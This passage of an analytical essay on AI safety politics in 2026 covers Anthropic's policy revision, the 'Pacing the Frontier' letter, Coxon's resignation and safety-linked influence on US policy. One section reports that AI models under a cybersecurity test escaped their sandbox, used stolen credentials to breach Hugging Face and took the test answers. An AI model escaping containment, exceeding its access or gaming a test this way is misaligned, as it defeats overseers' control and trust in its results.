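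In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, but says it broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this will make such promises harder to trust in future, including when companies or governments try to agree on a slowdown.

The revision follows from the case for building, because if stopping alone just hands the lead to someone worse, Anthropic should never have promised to do it. But that promise was some of the best evidence that Anthropic would behave differently from its rivals under pressure. Without it, outsiders have to rely more on the judgment of the company's leaders. Carlsmith had already written in 2025 that earlier revisions showed the limits of voluntary policies, especially as the stakes of competition rise.

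Anthropic now talks about pacing, which means controlling the speed of development without stopping it. Amodei compared the company to a driver who could drive at 200 miles per hour but chooses 90 and uses the extra time to work out how to drive safely. On November 30, 2026, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

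Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. But in its stock market filing, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the company probably did move the date. A bigger weakness is that the delay was short. METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as it did a year earlier. Even if all work stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

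### Whether rivals copied Anthropic's safety practices

Anthropic's answer to these critics is the "race to the top". The company tries to show that an AI developer can be careful and still succeed, so that competitors have to match its standards to attract staff and customers. In his November essay, which Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei explained one way this works. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that, "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have told them. Mowshowitz believes him, but suspects that some recruits praise the practice to seem like a good fit for Anthropic.

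Safety policies are the clearest example of possible copying. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. California and New York later passed laws requiring large developers to have such frameworks. Anthropic counts these developments as a success for its policy. The order of events supports that claim, but governments were also pushing for such policies. The British government had asked the leading companies to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed but accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' practices. This concession is more persuasive than Amodei's account because it weakens CA23's own argument.

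Companies can copy each other's exceptions as well. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's revision ten months later also made more of its safeguards depend on what competitors do. Both companies' promises became weaker, though they were under the same pressure and may not have copied each other.

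Amodei also points to decisions that cost Anthropic money. In October he replied to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed the company's failings, including computing deals worth $500 billion and the abandoned commitments. Amodei cited Anthropic's support for California's safety law when that was politically risky, its strict safeguards against the use of Claude to make biological weapons, and its decision to hold back the Mythos model from February to June. He estimated that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead through the delay. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but not that any rival followed its example.

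Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic starts a race on capabilities as well as safety, because rivals who have to match its safety practices also have to match its models. He adds that Amodei admits a company can lead on safety while its models are second or tied for first. If so, the race to the top is a reason to stay near the frontier but a weak reason to advance it.

### The break with former allies

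Anthropic once counted the AI safety community among its closest allies, but some prominent members had turned against it by the time it went public in November 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He added that many researchers he knows think it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This is his impression of their views, and they could believe this and still consider Anthropic the most careful company, because the first company to reach superintelligence would also be the first that could lose control of it.

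A leaked draft of a federal AI bill had deepened the distrust in October. The draft, which Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices, would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. The company's head of federal affairs replied that Anthropic wanted any override to be narrow and would revise the wording. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this reply missed the main problem. For people who had tolerated Anthropic's racing because it was supposed to give the company influence over the rules, the draft was a worrying sign of how it would use that influence.

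On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. The speakers included Coxon and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that Coxon wanted Anthropic to lobby governments and work with other companies to secure a complete ban. At noon a second group, Stop AI, blocked the entrance. Police arrested and cited four of its members, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*.

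The AI educator Rob Miles joined the protest too. A year earlier, he had said in a debate with Shapira that Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, though it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. After the protest, Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same offices. He told Tom's Hardware (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*) that Anthropic should stop recursive self-improvement and spend all its money lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty.

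The AI professor David Krueger doubted that the demonstrators would sway Anthropic's employees, some of whom he thought had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". The quarrel also divides people who don't work at the company. Buterin, who has counted Alexander among his heroes since he was a teenager, wrote his essay to explain why he now thinks Alexander is wrong.

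## How private belief becomes public warning

Few people at AI companies have explained their fears about superintelligence at the length Joe Carlsmith did. Those who want to warn the public more often sign a statement someone else wrote. Every signatory has to accept the same words, so the drafters leave out whatever would stop too many people from signing. Someone who resigns can write much more bluntly, but has no authority to speak for former colleagues. A chief executive can commit the whole company, but must consider how customers, regulators and investors will read every sentence.

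### Warnings before 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed, as did Hinton and Bengio. The statement contains no probability, date or proposal, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both sign it.

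None of those three chief executives had signed the March 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause in training. Musk did sign it, shortly after founding xAI, which he had not yet announced, according to AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They mentioned human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI, but their demands were about free speech. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred staff from criticising the company over safety, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to directors and regulators. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

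Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who gave their names, had refused to sign such an agreement when he left OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. In April 2025 he, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story about a fictional American company that automates its own research. In one ending, the company races on and its misaligned AI exterminates humanity in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people survive.

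A scenario spells out the steps its writers expect, so readers can argue with each one, which they cannot do with a 22-word statement. But each added detail makes the scenario less likely to come true as written, even though it also makes the story more vivid.

Kokotajlo later moved his forecast to a later date, then to an earlier one. By November 2026, after METR reported on how much AI was speeding up AI research, his baseline was once more an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to thezvi in *AI #194*. Thezvi also warns that if no explosion happens in 2027, everyone who thought one possible should lose some credibility, but not all of it.

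### What the drafters of "Pacing the Frontier" left out

Far more employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which had over 1,100 signatures when it appeared on July 28, 2026, and over 1,300 by September. The signatories write that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. They see a real risk that AI will then improve faster than people can understand or control it, and say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

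Mowshowitz strongly supports the letter and identified the drafting choices that brought in so many people. The drafters asked for preparations to slow AI down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote about "pacing", whereas earlier campaigners had demanded a pause or a shutdown. They also avoided spelling out the existential danger and did not use the word "extinction". People could therefore sign even if they thought it was too early to act or that others exaggerate the danger. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that they "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

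The 2026 letter's signatories made a specific request without mentioning extinction. Mowshowitz would have been more explicit about the danger, but he thinks the letter went about as far as it could without losing signatures. Signatories of the 2023 statement had mentioned extinction, but they proposed nothing specific.

The word "pace" also helped because people can disagree about what it means. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, uses it to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level gets built. Amodei has since used it to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders checking that they do. The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause".

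The signatories also did not promise to do anything themselves. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Most signatories are ordinary employees who could stop only by resigning. Sinofsky's complaint is much fairer when applied to Amodei, who could delay a model and later did.

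### Who signed, and what a signature shows

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, traces both to effective altruism. Page Hedley, who leads Guidelight with the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016, and Encode has taken money from two organisations linked to Jaan Tallinn. These ties matter because organisers choose the wording. But the article also wrongly describes the letter as a call for the government to slow AI down, and it does not explain how two small nonprofits could have pushed the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta into signing something they did not believe.

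Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao signed alongside Amodei, four of his co-founders and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Notebookcheck also lists as signatories DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. An OpenAI researcher known online as roon submitted his real name, but he said the organisers thought it would be cooler to use his online one. Mowshowitz considered SpaceX, which owns xAI, the only conspicuous absence.

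Mowshowitz also quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the companies' headcounts on LinkedIn. By the evening of July 28, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are a poor measure of how many people agree, because

share of staff who signed = share who agreed × share of those people who signed

Among Anthropic employees who agreed with the letter, one in five signed it if 49% of staff agreed, or seven in ten if only 14% did. The share of staff who signed was three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, but the same share could agree with the letter at both companies if Anthropic's employees were three times as willing to say so in public. They might well be, since their chief executive had signed.

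About one signatory in fifteen added a personal comment, and their views differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. But he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling. Laura Weidinger of Google began her comment with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity", which falls far short of predicting superintelligence.

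Anyone who signed accepted publicly that AI might soon improve faster than people can control. This is a weak version of the claim that catastrophe has a substantial probability, since it includes no number and no description of how bad losing control would be. Signatories did not have to agree that catastrophe is the default outcome, though Gao may believe it is. Sawyer apparently doubts that slowing down would help.

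A public list of names can also change what the people on it are willing to say. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge". An engineer may worry privately and suspect that many colleagues do too, but stay silent for fear of being the only one to speak up. After 1,100 colleagues have signed, the engineer knows that they worry, and all of them know that the others have seen the list, so the next person to speak takes a smaller risk.

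### Whether the letter came from the movements or from the hack

On July 21, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face. The models were taking a cybersecurity test inside a closed environment. They found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems and take the answers to the test.

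The letter's central request was in circulation before anyone outside OpenAI and Hugging Face knew about the hack, although the timing suggests that the hack produced the letter, and it surely helped to attract signatures. Anthropic had already said in June that the world would benefit from having a way to slow dangerous AI work or pause it for a time, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* adds that the company had called on its rivals that month to consider a coordinated pause.

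The letter also concerns the danger that AI will improve itself beyond human control. The attack on Hugging Face was different, because those models were trying to cheat on a test, not designing their successors. Good raised the idea of runaway self-improvement in 1959, and rationalists and effective altruists did more than anyone to keep it in circulation until the companies had relevant evidence. Anthropic published some in June, when it reported that Claude already wrote the large majority of the code the company merged into its own codebase.

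Some people signed the letter for reasons that had little to do with either movement. Dawn Song, a computer security expert at Berkeley and a vice president at Meta, cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. David Krueger, the AI professor, guessed that many people signed out of a general unease that had several causes. The movements probably had more influence on what the letter warned about than on who was worried enough to sign it.

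### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon wrote on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints the thread in full. Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to pace their work, but he feared that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

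Coxon, who is 27, had helped to make the models powerful by working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data before anyone teaches it how to behave. Most of the staff who had resigned over safety before him came from safety or policy teams.

He had known the argument for about a decade. At school he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and after university he lived in London among rationalists interested in government, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He still relates to rationalists, but not to some practices he associates with them, such as polyamory and veganism. He joined OpenAI in 2023 anyway. A friend told him that pretraining could be dangerous for the world, but he carried on, assuming that governments would coordinate a slowdown if necessary. He seems to have changed his mind because AI advanced faster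 than he expected and he no longer trusted anyone to slow it down.

Resigning cost Coxon money, which is good evidence that he means what he says and makes his warning more credible than a signature. It does not make him an authority on what thousands of other people believe. He told Mills that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He does still own OpenAI shares. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but worried that it might later under pressure.

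The Stanford Review presents the announcement as part of a campaign by effective altruists. It reports that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, that his social media account was less than a week old and had no followers, and that Kokotajlo and Encode's general counsel were among three people who reposted the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon says that he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. The two versions are consistent. Somebody clearly planned the publicity, but a person with no followers needs a plan to reach a wide audience, and the planning does not suggest that anyone told Coxon what to believe.

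The thread had more than 115 million views within a day or so and over 150 million by September 10, according to Forlini (2026). Coxon acknowledged that he had not exposed a secret, and Gizmodo was amazed that such old news caused this reaction. Fortune (2026) suggests that earlier resignations came too soon to have this effect. When Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, few people outside the industry felt strongly about AI. By September 2026, most Americans opposed the rapid building of data centers, and many already distrusted the companies. Fortune's explanation is plausible, but the hack and the prepared publicity must have helped too, and it is impossible to tell from one viral post which mattered most.

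### What Hubinger and Marks confirmed

Evan Hubinger replied the same night that "Jacob is correct" and put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% within the next decade. This is a milder claim than it first appears beside Coxon's. Coxon's deadline, the end of the decade, was only about four years away, even if the decade runs to the end of 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would give

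1 − 0.9^(4/10) ≈ 4%

over the first four. Hubinger may think that the danger is concentrated in those years, and "more than 10%" could mean a good deal more, but his number does not by itself support Coxon's deadline.

In a follow-up that attracted less attention, Hubinger said the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. Coxon similarly told CNN that current models might hack into something and damage infrastructure but were not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports.

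Samuel Marks's timeline was closer to Coxon's. He wrote that extinction or a similarly bad outcome "could happen in the next few years", and that senior employees tended to be more concerned. According to Nolan, he said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. Marks was speaking for himself, and neither he nor Hubinger had surveyed anyone. Their replies showed that two people who lead safety teams agreed with Coxon about the danger and would say so under their own names while still working at the company. No current OpenAI employee signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter by name.

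### Amodei's essay

On September 12, four days after Coxon's thread, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. He wrote that two developments had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which he thought a swarm of AI agents had behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective".

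Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the possible damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards. The disaster he described in detail was still far smaller than the one Hubinger had said that week was over 10% likely.

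His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

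Amodei also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because researchers would have had little use for the time. He compared studying the alignment of the weak models of that time to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, he argued, so researchers can now learn much more from them, and even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This argument is reasonable for laboratory research but weaker for everything else a slowdown requires. Companies and governments could have spent 2023 working out how to verify one another's promises. Three years later, Amodei signed a letter that said the world still lacked the tools to do this.

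Coxon probably influenced the essay's timing more than its content. Both developments that Amodei cited came before the resignation, and he is unlikely to have produced a three-step plan and a company commitment from scratch in four days. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly expressed support, but Donald Trump and the Chinese government rejected the idea.

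### Whether executives soften their words

Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, the companies' leaders are more worried than they say in public.

The clearest written evidence counts against Coxon. In a 2022 memo to staff, Amodei gave almost the same estimate as the 25% he later gave in public, so he did not reserve a more alarming number for his employees.

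Amodei's tone varies much more than his estimate of the risk. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), in January 2026 he criticised "doomerism" for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", but also thought the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. That November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and that with the right choices people could make the risks "very small".

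That can be consistent with 25%. Suppose that the risk is 1% if developers and governments choose well and 50% if they choose badly, and that both are equally likely. The overall risk is then

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 50% = 25.5%

A writer could honestly stress either the 1% or the 25.5%, but readers who saw only the 1% would be much less worried. Coxon's charge is more convincing as a claim about this kind of emphasis than about hidden beliefs.

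Altman is a better example of softening. At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 blog warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied by talking about jobs. After another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear, Altman said that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction. These remarks were public, so they don't reveal what he says in private, but he chose milder words for Congress than for his blog.

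"Pacing the Frontier" shows the same thing happening to a group. Gao believes that humanity's survival is at stake, but the statement he signed does not mention survival. This was not deceptive, since he gave his own view in a comment on the same website. But newspapers quote the statement far more than the comments, and the statement is milder than what some of its signatories think.

Employees may also say less than they want to. The interviews Palisade Research released in autumn 2026 included more former employees than current ones. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, attributes this mostly to cultural pressure at the companies and partly to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. Some Anthropic staff can speak very bluntly, as Hubinger and Marks have, but those two lead teams, and a junior researcher may feel less secure.

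Some chief executives may also be more open to pausing AI development in private than in public. Michael Trazzi, who organised protests at the companies' offices, claims to have seen private messages suggesting that two chief executives would support a pause if everyone else joined, but he has published no evidence. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander guesses that the claim is true and that the two are Hassabis and Amodei, though he gives a 25% chance that the second is Altman instead. In November, Amodei said publicly that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He may object only to a pause that authoritarian states would ignore, in which case the private messages, if they exist, would be consistent with his public position.

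Coxon weakened his claim the day after he made it, when he told Mills that serious leaders in the industry were "on record" as expecting the potential for human extinction. That fear is therefore already public. The fears he heard in private seem to have been more urgent and specific. He told Wired that colleagues at Anthropic described the next year or two as "endgame" and "crunch time", words that companies do not use in their press releases.

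### What the leaders of different companies say

Amodei talks about extreme risk in more detail than any other chief executive of a leading AI company. Altman tends to describe it as a problem of adjustment. Gold reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Altman said on a podcast, on the day of the July letter, that companies might have to pace AI to give society enough time to "harden around these new capability levels". Altman's chief scientist, Pachocki, has more bluntly called it risky to race towards AI that builds its own successors, and he favours binding rules that might slow every company down.

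Hassabis mostly talks about institutions. He has proposed an international body to set standards for new models, an idea that Altman and Musk endorsed. Google is more guarded than he is. When more than a hundred of its employees signed the July letter, it said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely.

Meta's leaders disagree openly. Its chief scientist, Zhao, signed the letter and wrote in his comment that unprecedented risks were coming, and that AI would soon exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. The day Zhao signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". Zuckerberg also expects superintelligence, but they disagree about how dangerous it would be. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry,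 was closer to Zuckerberg. He admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible.

Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%, a figure close to Amodei's, and signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. He has since built one of the largest AI companies. His whole reply to Amodei's September essay was "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman's reply was more useful because he promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and outsiders can check whether it has.

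## How the warnings reach the press and governments

An open letter or a resignation holds lawmakers' attention for a few weeks at most. Members of Congress rely much more on the staff who brief them and draft their bills, and few of those staff have a technical background. Since 2022, donors linked to effective altruism have paid to place people with technical backgrounds on congressional staffs.

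### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

The best-known of these programmes is the Horizon Fellowship. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, chooses people who know about AI or biotechnology, trains them in policy and helps them find a place in a congressional office, federal agency or think tank. Horizon then funds one or two years of full-time work there, according to its advertisement at Rutgers. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress and the agencies.

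The fellowship became controversial in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). The article reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Three senators who led work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

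Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called this a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and the fellows could help write laws about those companies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby funding foreign policy experts for congressional offices through a supposedly independent foundation.

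Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no particular policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and does not direct fellows to particular offices. His account partly conflicts with an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy, the funder, wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also wrote that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

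The fellows' work is easiest to trace in policy on computer chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that one fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researched them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips, but his office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had worked on it. Many people who have no interest in superintelligence also want to keep such chips from China's military, so these offices might have done the same without Horizon. Not all the fellows agree with effective altruists, and some have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI.

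Defenders of the fellowship say it is ordinary as well as lawful. TechCongress, a similar nonprofit, has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), and its founder copied the idea from a foundation that sends medical professionals to Congress. Zwetsloot argues that offices without their own experts are at the mercy of corporate lobbyists. This is a good defence of such fellowships in general, but Horizon is more unusual because it began with one dominant donor who had firm views on the subject. Skaggs's remedy of full disclosure would solve much of that problem without ending the programme.

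Horizon has grown considerably since 2023. The Washington Examiner reported in November 2025 that it had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, the White House, and the departments of Defense and Commerce. In July 2026 it was recruiting for 2027 and advertised more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026). Founders Pledge, a charity adviser that recommends donating to Horizon, reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who had finished the program had stayed in policy or public service. One or two years of funding can therefore affect who works on AI policy long after the funding ends.

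### Think tanks and testimony

Open Philanthropy spent far more on think tanks than on its first Horizon fellows. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before the center launched in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. In spring 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million to study biosecurity. Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, had been CSET's founding director. He also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for a few months in 2023.

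Bordelon reported that in April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed allies a plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND later said this was because the plan was not yet final. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risks. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

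Alstott's plan got from a think tank to a senator, but Congress did not adopt the licensing scheme. In October 2023 Matheny told RAND staff that their analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI. President Biden signed an executive order on AI that month, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

RAND says it has strict rules to stop funders from influencing its conclusions. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat that effective altruism was not "particularly helpful" for AI policy. He invited anyone to try pushing an ideology at RAND, which he said "is not set up to do that". Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, denied that effective altruists had duped American officials, saying many officials had worked on AI long before the movement reached Washington. Beall was defending his former colleagues, but the Pentagon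 did open a joint AI centre in 2018, four years before Horizon existed.

Bordelon wrote in 2023 that researchers linked to effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. By September 2026, company leaders were warning governments in person. Yáñez-Richards (2026) reports in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council no state or company could manage the risks of AI alone.

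### Grants for journalism

Some of the same donors pay for reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, publishes Transformer and helps place reporters in other newsrooms. According to the center, its funders have no say in editorial decisions.

Transformer discloses such ties where they matter. Its article on where Anthropic's employees might donate says that Transformer receives funding from Coefficient Giving, and that the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and a charity director quoted in the article have both given money to Tarbell. All three could benefit from the donations or help to direct them. The article also includes an accusation that Coefficient Giving serves Anthropic's interests, which is some evidence of Transformer's independence, because an outlet that protected its funder would probably have left the accusation out.

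Readers cannot tell from a disclosure which stories an outlet would have chosen with different funding. A grant for AI reporting could change an outlet's coverage even if no one slants a story, because a newsroom with another AI reporter publishes more about AI.

Critics allege something much more organised. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner ran an investigation into tech donors funding a media fellowship, which the headline described as "shaping coverage of their pet issue". In May 2026 the New York Post claimed that effective altruists had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in major newsrooms. Awesome Capital's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026) reposts the story. The Post's most famous example is the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, whom it accuses of using his column to raise money for the movement. Asking readers to donate to charity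 is poor evidence about how a newspaper covers AI. A better test would compare stories by grant-funded reporters with their colleagues' stories on the same events.

### Where California's AI law came from

California's SB 53 is a good case for tracing the AI safety community's influence on law, because it followed a failed bill, SB 1047, that was much closer to what the community wanted. State senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047 in 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to hire outside auditors. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang 2024) describes it as a bill about mass casualties, huge financial losses and even human extinction, whereas the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had also treated discrimination and bias as safety problems.

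Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for advice. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. The group recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener based SB 53 largely on these recommendations. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

| Provision of SB 53 | Where the idea came from |
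|---|---|
| Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks | The companies' voluntary safety policies, starting with Anthropic's in 2023 |
| Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state | Long-standing practice in fields such as aviation, which the governor's experts recommended for AI |
| Developers may not punish certain employees for warning of catastrophic danger | Ordinary whistleblower law, extended to a demand that AI company staff made in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter |
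| The state must plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster | SB 1047, with support from campaigners who want access to AI shared more widely |

So the AI safety community supplied one of SB 53's main provisions almost directly and part of another. It had more influence on which harms the law covers. SB 53 addresses catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, including through an AI model escaping its developer's control. It doesn't cover an employer's discriminatory hiring software. Two of the bill's three sponsors, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, work on AI safety, and the third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic policy.

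The community also lost much of what it had sought in the earlier bill. SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown switch or outside audits, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation.

Later bills revived both ideas. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill with transparency rules similar to SB 53's. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that it would also make frontier developers hire licensed auditors to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. In exchange, it would override state laws on AI development for three years, and safety advocates disagreed about whether this was worth it. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that two other representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Advocates had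 asked for a shutdown switch for years, but the hack gave the bill's sponsors a much better argument for one.

### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

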